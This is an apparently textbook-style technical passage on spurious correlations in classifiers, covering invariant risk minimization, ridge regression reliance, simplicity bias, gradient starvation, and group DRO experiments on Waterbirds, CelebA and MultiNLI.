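Here $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$, and $v$ is any classifier that uses the same representation. Among the pairs of $\Phi$ and $w$ that meet this condition, IRM picks the one with the lowest total risk. A classifier that uses only the grass should be 80% confident in the first country and 90% in the second, so no single classifier on that representation is optimal in both.

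The constraint is hard to optimize, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. For each environment, the penalty measures how steeply the loss changes when all the model's outputs are scaled slightly up or down. If rescaling them would lower the loss in some environment, the model is too confident or not confident enough there, and the penalty is positive.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built it in three steps:

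1. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. They flipped each label with probability 25%, so that the digit's shape predicts the final label 75% of the time.
3. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

Across both training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. Their log-odds weights are about 1.73 and 1.10, so this is the earlier example with different numbers. The results below are averages over ten runs.

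| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM mostly learned the colour. Its training accuracy is slightly above 85%, the most that any rule based on shape and colour can reach on new data from the same two environments. This suggests that the network also memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was more than 16 points lower than ERM's in the training environments but almost 50 points higher in the test environment.

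Minimizing the worst environment's loss would not have solved the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that worst-case training over environments, like worst-case training over groups, finds a stationary point of the loss on some weighted mixture of them. In any mixture of the two training environments, the colour is right between 80% and 90% of the time, so it is still more reliable than the shape. Group DRO with groups defined by both label and colour differs because in some of its groups the colour is always wrong.

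### Whether invariant risk minimization works

The main criticism of IRM is that it often fails to remove the attribute under conditions that real datasets are likely to meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues study data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have one that varies by environment. When the input is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, it relies on the varying features. Photographs have a great many dimensions of varying features, but Nagarajan and colleagues note that most practical settings have at most three or four training domains.

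In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the penalized objective and behaves almost exactly like the intended one on the training distribution. In environments far enough from the training ones, it matches the ERM solution on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero where the varying features' correlations reverse. So a good score on IRM's objective doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, although the construction doesn't show that training would find this predictor.

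IRMv1 can even do worse than ERM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* IRMv1 works as intended in the original setting. They then make shape match the label 90% of the time, and colour match it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Under squared loss, with infinite data and a very strong penalty, IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. When colour matches the label only 10% of the time, IRMv1 has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the predictor that ignores colour. All three predict the same labels, so IRMv1's higher loss comes from the confidence of its predictions.

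IRMv1 can fail because its penalty measures only whether rescaling the outputs would lower the loss. A predictor that mixes shape and colour can satisfy the penalty in every environment without being invariant. Adding more environments in which colour predicts the label correctly more than 72% of the time doesn't fix this. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

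Kamath and colleagues also point out that the original experiment chose IRM's settings using results from the test environment, while choosing ERM's arbitrarily. IRM's accuracy depends heavily on how its settings are chosen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine algorithms under identical conditions and averaged each one's accuracy over held-out environments. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.2% when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test environment, but 51.8% when they used held-out data from the training environments and 36.3% when they used cross-validation across environments. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports later results from the same benchmark, 51.5% for ERM and 52.0% for IRM. These averages aren't comparable with the original 66.9%, which comes from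 a single test environment, but they show little advantage for IRM when its settings are chosen without test data.

IRM does better when the training environments differ clearly in the strength of the spurious pattern, as Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found on variants of Colored MNIST. The most favourable recent evidence comes from text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built misleading patterns by three mechanisms:

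- **Label-generated:** They inserted a word associated with the label before neutral words such as "the".
- **Confounded:** A random variable influenced both the label and the inserted feature.
- **Selected:** They kept more of the examples in which an existing feature agreed with the label.

Grunenwald and colleagues applied each of the three mechanisms to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. When the test data reversed the pattern, IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new data that resembled the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM. These results fit the argument that ERM exploits a pattern whatever its origin, and they show that IRM can work against all three mechanisms. But the researchers constructed the environments to expose the pattern, and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed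 language model. A developer who doesn't know which pattern to look for may have no such environments. The researchers also cite earlier work that found limited benefits from using MultiNLI's natural genres as environments.

### How much a regression model relies on the attribute

In the 80% example, the attribute carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a case where the attribute adds no such information. The label is a linear function of the core features plus random noise, and the attribute is correlated with the core features but has no further connection to the label, so the correct weight on the attribute is zero.

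Their measure of reliance works by swapping part of the input. Take a picture of a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an object from an unrelated picture, and keep the water. If the model's output still tends to match the original label, the background must be responsible. With $c$ and $a$ now standing for lists of numbers, $\tilde c$ for the unrelated core features and $f$ for the model's output, the measure is a covariance:

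$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f([\tilde c,\, a]),\; y\bigr)$$

It is zero for a model that ignores the attribute.

The model is ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, and with more examples than weights, the expected reliance on the attribute is zero. With the penalty, the model uses the attribute, because splitting the weight between two correlated inputs gives similar predictions with a smaller penalty. For example, replacing weights of 1 and 0 with two weights of 0.5 reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5.

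A two-input version shows the effect. Let the core feature and the attribute each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, let the label equal the core feature, and assume unlimited data. The solution is then

$$w_c = \frac{1+\lambda-0.81}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.81},\qquad w_a = \frac{0.9\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.81},\qquad \mathcal{C}=0.9\,w_a$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Core weight | Attribute weight | Reliance $\mathcal{C}$ |
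|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Reliance rises with the penalty at first, then falls because a very strong penalty shrinks all of the model's outputs towards zero. In the last row, the model depends almost equally on both inputs, but this is not a success because it predicts very little with either.

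An attribute's simplicity also affects how much a model relies on it. Bombari and Mondelli call an attribute simple when most of its variation lies in a few directions, as when all the pixels of a background turn bluer together. They measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the attribute's covariance matrix, which is the variance in its most variable direction. Their upper bound on reliance rises with this eigenvalue and falls when more of the attribute's variation is independent of the core features. An upper bound can't show that reliance itself rises, but their experiments suggest that it does. In 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks, they transformed the backgrounds to spread the variation more evenly over all directions. The model then relied less on the background, and its test loss went up.

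The test loss went up because the background helps a model that has imperfect estimates of the core weights, as long as boats in the test data also tend to appear on blue water. With limited, noisy data, a small penalty $\lambda$ lowers the test loss by stabilizing the weights. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough examples per weight, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the attribute is positive and still rises with $\lambda$. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on data that resembles the training set, which is standard practice, will therefore choose a model that uses the attribute.

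Relying on the attribute causes errors when the attribute and the core features become unrelated. If the model's output and the noise-free label are both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error is then at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the model's reliance on the attribute. A reliance of 0.6 means an error of at least 0.4.

The theorem covers Gaussian data and a linear model. Bombari and Mondelli extend the analysis to one kind of very wide non-linear model, which behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty even when the developer sets $\lambda$ to zero. So setting $\lambda$ to zero may not stop larger models from relying on the misleading attribute.

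### Is the test distribution at fault?

A defender of ERM could argue that it met the objective the developer set. In the 80% example, no rule is more accurate on the training distribution than following the attribute. Colored MNIST deliberately changes the distribution between training and test, so the problem may be the test rather than the training method.

That is partly right. Suppose the two rules from the 80% example meet populations with different shares of people for whom the attribute misleads:

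| Share for whom the attribute misleads | Accuracy of the attribute rule | Accuracy of the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in training) | 95% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% |

The attribute rule's average accuracy falls from 95% to 10% entirely because the mix of groups changes. ERM doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new mix, so a developer who expects the mix to change should train or test for the new one.

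But the attribute rule is right for 100% of the majority and 0% of the minority in every row. In the first row, where nothing has changed since training, the 5% of people in the minority still get the wrong answer every time, so a change in the test distribution can't be the cause. A test set with more of these people only makes the problem easier to see and measure.

The same is true of Colored MNIST. Digits with a misleading colour make up 90% of the test environment, so ERM's overall accuracy of 17.1% means it got at most 19% of them right. Such digits also make up 15% of the training data, so new examples from the training environments would include the same share, and a model that relies on colour would get most of those wrong too.

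The defence is stronger when the problem is a gap in the data, with no training examples of a group at all. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, the training loss gives no direct information about cows on sand, however the groups are weighted.

When a group is present in the training data, a defender of ERM can fairly blame the developer for choosing the wrong objective, but choosing a different one lowers average accuracy. In the 80% example, a model that follows the core feature in half of the cases where it disagrees with the misleading attribute scores 87.5% on average and 40% in the minority groups. Following the core feature in all of those cases gives 80% on average and 80% in the minority groups. No rule can get any of the minority right and still reach 95% on average.

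If sharper photographs raised the core feature's reliability to 99%, the most accurate rule would also serve the minority well. So even when the test distribution hasn't changed, the problem can be that the inputs contain too little information about the label. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that this depends on where the labels come from. If the labels are people's descriptions of the same images the model receives, the image nearly determines the label. But an X-ray may leave real doubt about the result of a biopsy, and an attribute correlated with that result can then keep lowering the average loss however many X-rays the developer collects.

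## Why training learns the easy pattern first

A model that identifies the core feature correctly only 80% of the time can lower its average loss by also using the background. That doesn't explain why classifiers often use the background even when the core feature is perfectly reliable. In a sharp photograph, for example, a bird's shape is enough to tell whether it is a waterbird, so a rule based on shape alone could be right in every group.

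Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the cause in deliberately easy tasks, where the core feature determines the label and has the same distribution in training and test data. The attribute takes only two values during training and is unrelated to the core feature among examples with the same label. It also has its own entry in the input, so the model doesn't have to separate it from the core feature. If any of these conditions didn't hold, the model could fail for a different reason. For example, if the test photographs show birds half hidden behind reeds, accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to the background.

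### Four points

The simplest task of this kind has only four possible inputs. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the core feature equals the label, and the attribute $a$ equals the label in all but a fraction $q < 1/2$ of examples. The input is the pair $[y, a]$, and a linear classifier computes the score $w_c\,y + w_a\,a$ and predicts its sign.

The margin of an example is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Every majority example has a margin of $w_c + w_a$ and every minority example has a margin of $w_c - w_a$. The max-margin classifier separates the training data with the largest distance to the nearest example, or equivalently has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

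$$\min\; w_c^2 + w_a^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_c + w_a \ge 1,\quad w_c - w_a \ge 1$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_c \ge 1$, so the solution is $w_c = 1$ and $w_a = 0$. It ignores the attribute completely. The minority's share doesn't appear in the problem, so the solution is the same whether the minority makes up half of the data or consists of a single example. (With more varied inputs, Nagarajan and colleagues find a geometric effect that makes even the max-margin classifier use the attribute.)

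If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, approaches the max-margin direction as training time goes to infinity. In the limit, then, the classifier ignores the attribute. But real training stops after a finite time, when the attribute can still have a substantial weight.

### The first step

The exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, leads to similar training behaviour and is easier to solve. Suppose both weights start at zero and the attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time. Every example then has the same loss, so the first step moves each weight by the step size $s$ times the average product of its input and the label. That average is 1 for the core feature and $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ for the attribute.

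After one step, the core weight is $s$ and the attribute weight is $0.9s$. Majority examples have a margin of $1.9s$ and minority examples have a margin of $0.1s$. The logistic loss halves these numbers but keeps their ratios the same. Without a correlation, the attribute's average would be zero and the first step would not change its weight.

The classifier now labels all four inputs correctly, but the minority inputs only narrowly. With a stronger attribute, it would mislabel them after the first step. If the attribute's entry is $2$ or $-2$ instead of $1$ or $-1$, its weight moves by $1.8s$, and the minority's margin is $s - 3.6s = -2.6s$. This happens even though the core feature is perfectly reliable and just as simple as the attribute.

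### Why the error fades so slowly

For the four-point dataset and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the whole course of training. If $t$ is the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the margins are

$$w_c + w_a = \ln\bigl(1 + 2(1-q)t\bigr), \qquad w_c - w_a = \ln(1 + 2qt)$$

With a minority of 5%, training goes as follows.

| Training time $t$ | Majority margin | Minority margin | Core weight | Attribute weight | Attribute weight / core weight |
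|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.40 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 7.55 | 4.62 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.46 | 11.51 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The attribute weight rises towards $\tfrac12\ln 19$, or about 1.47, and stays there. The attribute's relative influence on the classifier shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger.

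At $t = 100$, the attribute weight barely moves because the majority and minority pull it in opposite directions with nearly equal strength. Under the exponential loss, an example's pull equals its loss, and the total pull is about 0.0050 for the majority and about 0.0045 for the minority. Both groups pull the core weight up, but the average loss is by then less than 1% of its starting value, so little gradient remains to raise the core weight. From there, the core weight grows roughly like $\ln t$, and the ratio of the attribute weight to the core weight shrinks roughly like $1.47/\ln t$.

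Halving the ratio therefore takes roughly the square of the training time. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a training time of about $10^{64}$.

The ratio matters for new examples in which the core feature is harder to see. Suppose a photograph shows only part of a bird, so its core entry is 0.3 instead of 1. At $t = 100$, the classifier still gets this example right if it belongs to the majority, but gets it wrong if it belongs to the minority, because its margin is then $0.3 \times 3.83 - 1.43 = -0.28$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the classifier gets the example right in either group.

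Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result beyond four points. They prove upper and lower bounds proportional to $1/\ln t$ for any task that meets their conditions, as long as the core features of the training examples have the same distribution in both groups. The factor in front of $1/\ln t$ is zero when the groups are equal in size and increases with the imbalance. In a simulation with 2,048 examples and the logistic loss, the attribute's part of the weights seemed to level off, at a higher value when the correlation was stronger.

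### An experiment with duplicated images

In real data, the small number of minority examples also changes the geometry of the problem, because a few examples are easier to fit than many. Nagarajan and colleagues needed to change the groups' shares without changing the set of distinct images. They did it by copying:

1. They took a set of images and made two copies of each. One copy got an attribute that agreed with the label, and the other got one that disagreed.
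2. They used these balanced images as the control dataset.
3. For the second dataset, they duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority images by 10 to 1.

Duplicates add no new points to separate, so both datasets have the same max-margin classifier. Any difference must come from how training proceeds.

They ran the experiment on handwritten digits with a fully connected network, where the attribute was an extra image channel whose pixels were all on or all off. They also ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a residual network and a coloured line as the attribute. In both cases, the network trained on the 10-to-1 dataset lost more accuracy when the attribute's strength or its relation to the label changed in the test images.

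This is good evidence that imbalance alone can increase reliance on an attribute in non-linear networks. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary photographs, because the researchers inserted the attributes themselves and the CIFAR-10 version had only 5,000 distinct images, which kept its overall accuracy low.

Copying an example ten times affects the average loss in the same way as multiplying its weight by ten. So reweighting can matter even in a network that could fit every example, because it changes the path training takes before the losses reach zero. In the four-point dataset, weighting the groups equally would keep the model's weight on the attribute at zero throughout training.

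### Simplicity bias

The core feature and the attribute are equally easy to use in the four-point dataset, but in photographs the attribute is usually easier. A patch of blue is enough to suggest water, whereas a duck's shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels and varies with its pose.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple patterns before complex ones and to keep relying on them. Nagarajan and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020), among others, with using it to explain why networks rely on spurious attributes. In that account, the attribute and the core feature typically both predict the training labels perfectly, and the network relies on the attribute because it is simpler, for example because a straight line can separate its values. The statistical effect in the four-point dataset does not require perfect prediction or a simpler attribute.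 The two explanations are compatible, and both effects would increase a network's reliance on an attribute that is common and simple.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tracks what a 50-layer residual network learns first on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, or passes through the training data, the researchers recorded the network's average raw scores for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background levelled off much sooner than those for the bird. But a cut-out bird is an unusual input for a network that has only seen whole photographs, which could explain some of the delay.

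The paper also gives a condition for when the attribute comes first. Let $\beta_a$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the attribute and the core feature. If

$$\beta_a\,(1 - 2q) > \beta_c$$

then there is a period at the start of training in which the minority's expected margin is negative and the majority's is positive. During this period, the minority's loss at that margin is above $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half. Training has made the predictions for the minority worse than random guesses.

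With a 5% minority, the factor $1 - 2q$ is 0.9, as in the first step. In Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images go against the usual pattern, an attribute about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature would be enough. In CelebA, about 45% of the images go against the pattern if blond men and non-blond women count as the minority groups, so the attribute would have to be almost ten times as strong. However, the 45% combines two very different classes, since 94% of the blond people are women but only 48% of the others are men.

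This analysis covers only the beginning of training and doesn't specify how long that period lasts. It treats a very wide network as a linear model on fixed features (the neural tangent kernel regime), so it leaves out how a network develops new features. It also doesn't give values for the two strengths, so a developer can't use the condition to predict what will happen on a new dataset.

Research on simplicity bias more broadly lacks a standard definition or measure of an easy feature. If "simple" only means "learned early", then saying that networks learn simple features early explains nothing. To test the claim properly, researchers have to define "simple" before training starts.

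### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains why the model learns the attribute first, and an effect called gradient starvation can explain why the core feature stays weak afterwards. Once an easy feature has made the loss on most examples small, those examples contribute little gradient for learning other features. If the background alone brings the model to 99% confidence in the correct class under cross-entropy, the gradient on the score falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The gradient for learning the bird's shape is then one-fiftieth of what it would have been at the start.

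An attribute with larger entries can greatly slow the learning of the core feature. Suppose both features always point to the right label in training, but the attribute's entry is three times as large. Under the exponential loss, the total margin at time $t$ is $\ln(1 + 10t)$. The attribute contributes nine tenths of it and the core feature one tenth, because the attribute's weight grows three times as large and multiplies an input three times as large. At $t = 100$, the core feature contributes 0.69, compared with $\ln(1 + 100) = 4.62$ if the attribute had been absent.

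So the model learns the easy feature first and, because of it, learns less about the core feature than it otherwise would. In this example, reversing the attribute on a new input gives a margin of about −5.5, which means the model misclassifies the input with high confidence.

Minority examples limit how much the model relies on the attribute, since the attribute can't reduce their loss. In the four-point example with a 5% minority, if the attribute's entry is very large, its contribution to the margin settles at 1.47 almost immediately. The model gets the minority wrong until the core feature's contribution exceeds 1.47, at about $t = 7.7$. With a 0.1% minority, the attribute's contribution settles at 3.45, and the core feature's contribution doesn't exceed that until about $t = 484$. The rarer the minority, the longer the model takes to get it right, and it never does if training stops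 first.

### A simple attribute against a feature that needs two inputs

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, fix the meaning of "simple" in advance. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches of examples.) Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the first two:

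$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they are the same. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the model has to combine them, and a linear rule on these two inputs gets at most three of the four combinations right. The third number is the attribute. It matches the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is $q$, and the model can use it directly. The remaining $d - 3$ numbers are noise.

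The model is a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Training adjusts both sets of weights. Four neurons would be enough to compute the label exactly. Every batch consists of new examples, so a failure here can't come from overfitting a small training set.

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the weights of the neurons through training and find three phases:

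- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each neuron, the weight on the attribute takes on the same sign as the neuron's output weight, if it didn't have it already. From then on, the two reinforce each other.
- **Phase Ib** brings exponential growth in the attribute weights. By the end, the network predicts the attribute's label for almost every input. Majority examples have positive margins, and minority examples have negative margins of about the same size.
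- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The attribute weights grow more slowly because the majority's loss is already small. They are now large enough to suppress the core feature almost completely.

In the early phases, the weights for both features grow geometrically and nothing suppresses the core feature, but its initial boost is about $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller than the attribute's. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. The attribute's lead then cuts off the gradient in Phase II, the same kind of starvation as in the linear calculation.

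The main theorem is that as $d$ grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority. This holds after training on a number of examples that would be enough to learn XOR if the attribute were absent. The network could therefore learn the core feature in that time, but the attribute prevents it from doing so. The theorem doesn't establish whether the network would learn the core feature with longer training.

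### Why the size of the minority matters

The theorem requires the minority's share to shrink faster than $1/\ln d$. The condition comes from how the attribute weight $w_a$ of a neuron changes at each step in Phase II:

$$\Delta w_a \approx s\,w_a\left[\,1 - q - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the typical size of the margins, and the fraction is the model's confidence in the label that the attribute points to. The attribute weight grows while that confidence is below the attribute's reliability, $1 - q$, and shrinks once it is above. With a 5% minority, growth stops at 95% confidence, where the margin is $\ln 19$, or 2.94. By the end of the period that the theorem covers, the margin has reached about $\ln\ln d$, so the confidence is about $1 - 1/\ln d$. If the minority's share is smaller than about $1/\ln d$, the weight keeps growing throughout that period.

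Because the logarithm grows slowly, the minority's share can shrink slowly as $d$ grows and still meet the condition. For example, $1/\ln d$ is 0.22 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for a million, though these figures aren't cut-offs, because the theorem concerns the limit as $d$ goes to infinity. A fixed share such as 5% doesn't meet the condition, however large $d$ becomes.

For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealized single neuron in which the attribute weight has already settled. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate $2q(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$ and eventually overtakes it. If the core weight starts at 0.001, their formula gives these times, where time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size:

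| Minority share | Margin at which the attribute stops growing | Growth rate of the core weight | Time until the core weight overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

A smaller minority hurts the core feature mostly by slowing its growth. The calculated times are only a guide to the trend, because the calculation ignores how the growing core weight affects the margins and how the many neurons in a full network influence one another.

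LaBonte and Muthukumar found support for this account in simulations. They trained networks on inputs of 100 numbers, using batches of 5,000 examples, and compared plain XOR with versions that included the attribute at different minority shares. They tracked the weights in networks with 10 neurons and the groups' average margins in networks with 50. With no attribute, the network learned XOR. With a small minority, the attribute dominated and the minority's average margin was strongly negative. With larger minorities, the attribute weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the core feature around step 500. At the largest shares, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

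Even then, the network still represented the attribute, with some neurons responding to the core feature and others to the attribute. This matters for methods that retrain only the last layer, because they assume that the core feature is present in the network. Methods that look for minority examples among a model's early mistakes similarly assume that the network learns the attribute first.

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, inputs of $1$ and $-1$, and a single core feature competing with a single attribute, while photographs may contain several of each. There is no full proof for fixed minority shares, only the analysis of the idealized neuron and the simulations.

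### Large learning rates

The order of learning depends on how training proceeds, so the learning rate, or step size, might change the outcome. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that larger rates made networks rely less on spurious attributes.

They trained several types of network on artificial patterns, on modified digits and photographs, and on CelebA and Waterbirds. In most experiments, they kept the learning rate constant and trained until the network classified every training example correctly, so the runs with small rates didn't simply stop too early to fit the data. On test sets in which the attribute no longer predicted the label, accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. For CelebA and Waterbirds, they used a transformer that had already learned from a large collection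 of photographs, and worst-group accuracy rose too. (They describe CelebA with gender as the core feature and hair colour as the attribute, the reverse of the usual task.)

The $1/\ln t$ result alone predicts only a modest benefit from a larger learning rate. With very small steps, raising the learning rate tenfold is equivalent to training ten times as long, which reduces the ratio of the weights from 0.37 to 0.24 in the 5% example. Barsbey and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on confident mistakes.

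Early in training, the network follows the attribute at any learning rate. A large rate then makes its weights and scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident about majority and minority examples alike. For the majority, the loss falls towards zero. For the minority, the loss keeps rising with the size of the wrong score. Suppose the network follows the attribute with the same margin size everywhere and the minority makes up 5% of the batch:

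| Size of the margins | Minority's share of the loss | Minority's share of the gradient on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
| 3 | 77% | 51% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% |

Minority examples dominate the gradient once the margins exceed 2.94, which is also when LaBonte and Muthukumar's attribute weight stops growing. Small steps approach that point gradually, but large steps can overshoot it, and the next updates then reduce the attribute weight sharply. The effect resembles reweighting in favour of the minority, but it needs no group labels. Barsbey and colleagues argue that with a small learning rate, the network can keep its attribute-based rule and memorize the exceptions.

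They tested the mechanism by recording the peak share of the batch loss that came from minority examples during training. Networks with a higher peak were more accurate on the balanced test sets. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the learning rate could affect both the peak and the accuracy in some other way. A stronger test would hold the minority's share of the loss down while keeping the learning rate high.

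Larger learning rates also matched or beat changes in batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two alternative training methods on the combination of accuracy, compressibility and use of the core feature. However, the main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Training also becomes unstable when the rate is too high, which limits the benefit. Barsbey and colleagues left out rates at which training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25%. They say they do not have a complete explanation of the effect.

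The XOR theorem is consistent with these results because its proof requires a learning rate much smaller than $1/(\ln d)^3$, which excludes the large steps that appear to help.

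## How models fit rare training examples and fail on new ones

A large network that has learned to label birds by their background can still fit the exceptions by using details specific to those photographs. It then labels every training image correctly but still misclassifies many new images of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019. They also showed that with a strong penalty on the weights, the model instead fits the rare group poorly even in training.

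### Fitting the rare group or giving it up

Starting from pretrained weights, they trained a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They trained each network once with ERM and once with group DRO under each of the settings below. The penalty is on the squared weights (an L2 penalty), as in ridge regression.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
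|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | penalty 0.0001, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | penalty 0.0001, learning rate 0.0001, 50 epochs | no penalty, 20 epochs |
| Strong penalty | penalty 1.0, learning rate 0.00001 | penalty 0.1, learning rate 0.00001 | penalties from 0.01 to 10, no benefit |
| Early stopping | standard, but 1 epoch | standard, but 1 epoch | standard, but 3 epochs |

The results, in per cent:

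| Setting | Dataset | ERM: average test | ERM: worst group, training | ERM: worst group, test | Group DRO: average test | Group DRO: worst group, training | Group DRO: worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 | 99.9 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
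| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 94.6 | 14.2 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Under the standard settings, ERM fitted at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples on every dataset, so a failure to fit the group during training can't explain the poor test results. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 59 points from training to test data, while average accuracy fell by 5.

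The Waterbirds average hides the failure especially well, because waterbirds on land count only for their 1.2% share of the training set.

Group DRO hardly helps here, because every group's training loss is already close to zero. Its worst-group test accuracy was the same as ERM's on CelebA and 0.7 points higher on MultiNLI.

Waterbirds is an exception. Group DRO reached 76.9% there and ERM 60.0%, although according to the paper's discussion group DRO brought no improvement in this regime. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, too small for the choice of test images to explain a 17-point difference. Group DRO may have changed the path of training before the losses reached zero, as reweighting can. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

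With the strong penalty, neither method could fit every example, and the choice of objective mattered a great deal. ERM sacrificed the rare group, while group DRO fitted most of it and reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Compared with the better of the two ERM runs on each dataset, these are gains of 25 and 46 points. Early stopping had a similar effect, and on MultiNLI it was the only form of extra regularization that helped. (Some early-stopping models have lower accuracy on training data than on test data, probably because the training figures include predictions from early in the first epoch.)

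On Waterbirds, ERM's test accuracy on the rare group was 60.0% when it fit that group's training examples and 21.3% when it didn't. On CelebA the accuracies were 41.1% and 37.8%, a difference too small to mean much with 180 blond men in the test set. The strong-penalty runs also used a smaller learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

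Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after tuning the penalties, stopping times and, for group DRO, a correction for group size. "Equal sampling" means drawing training examples from each group with equal probability.

| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

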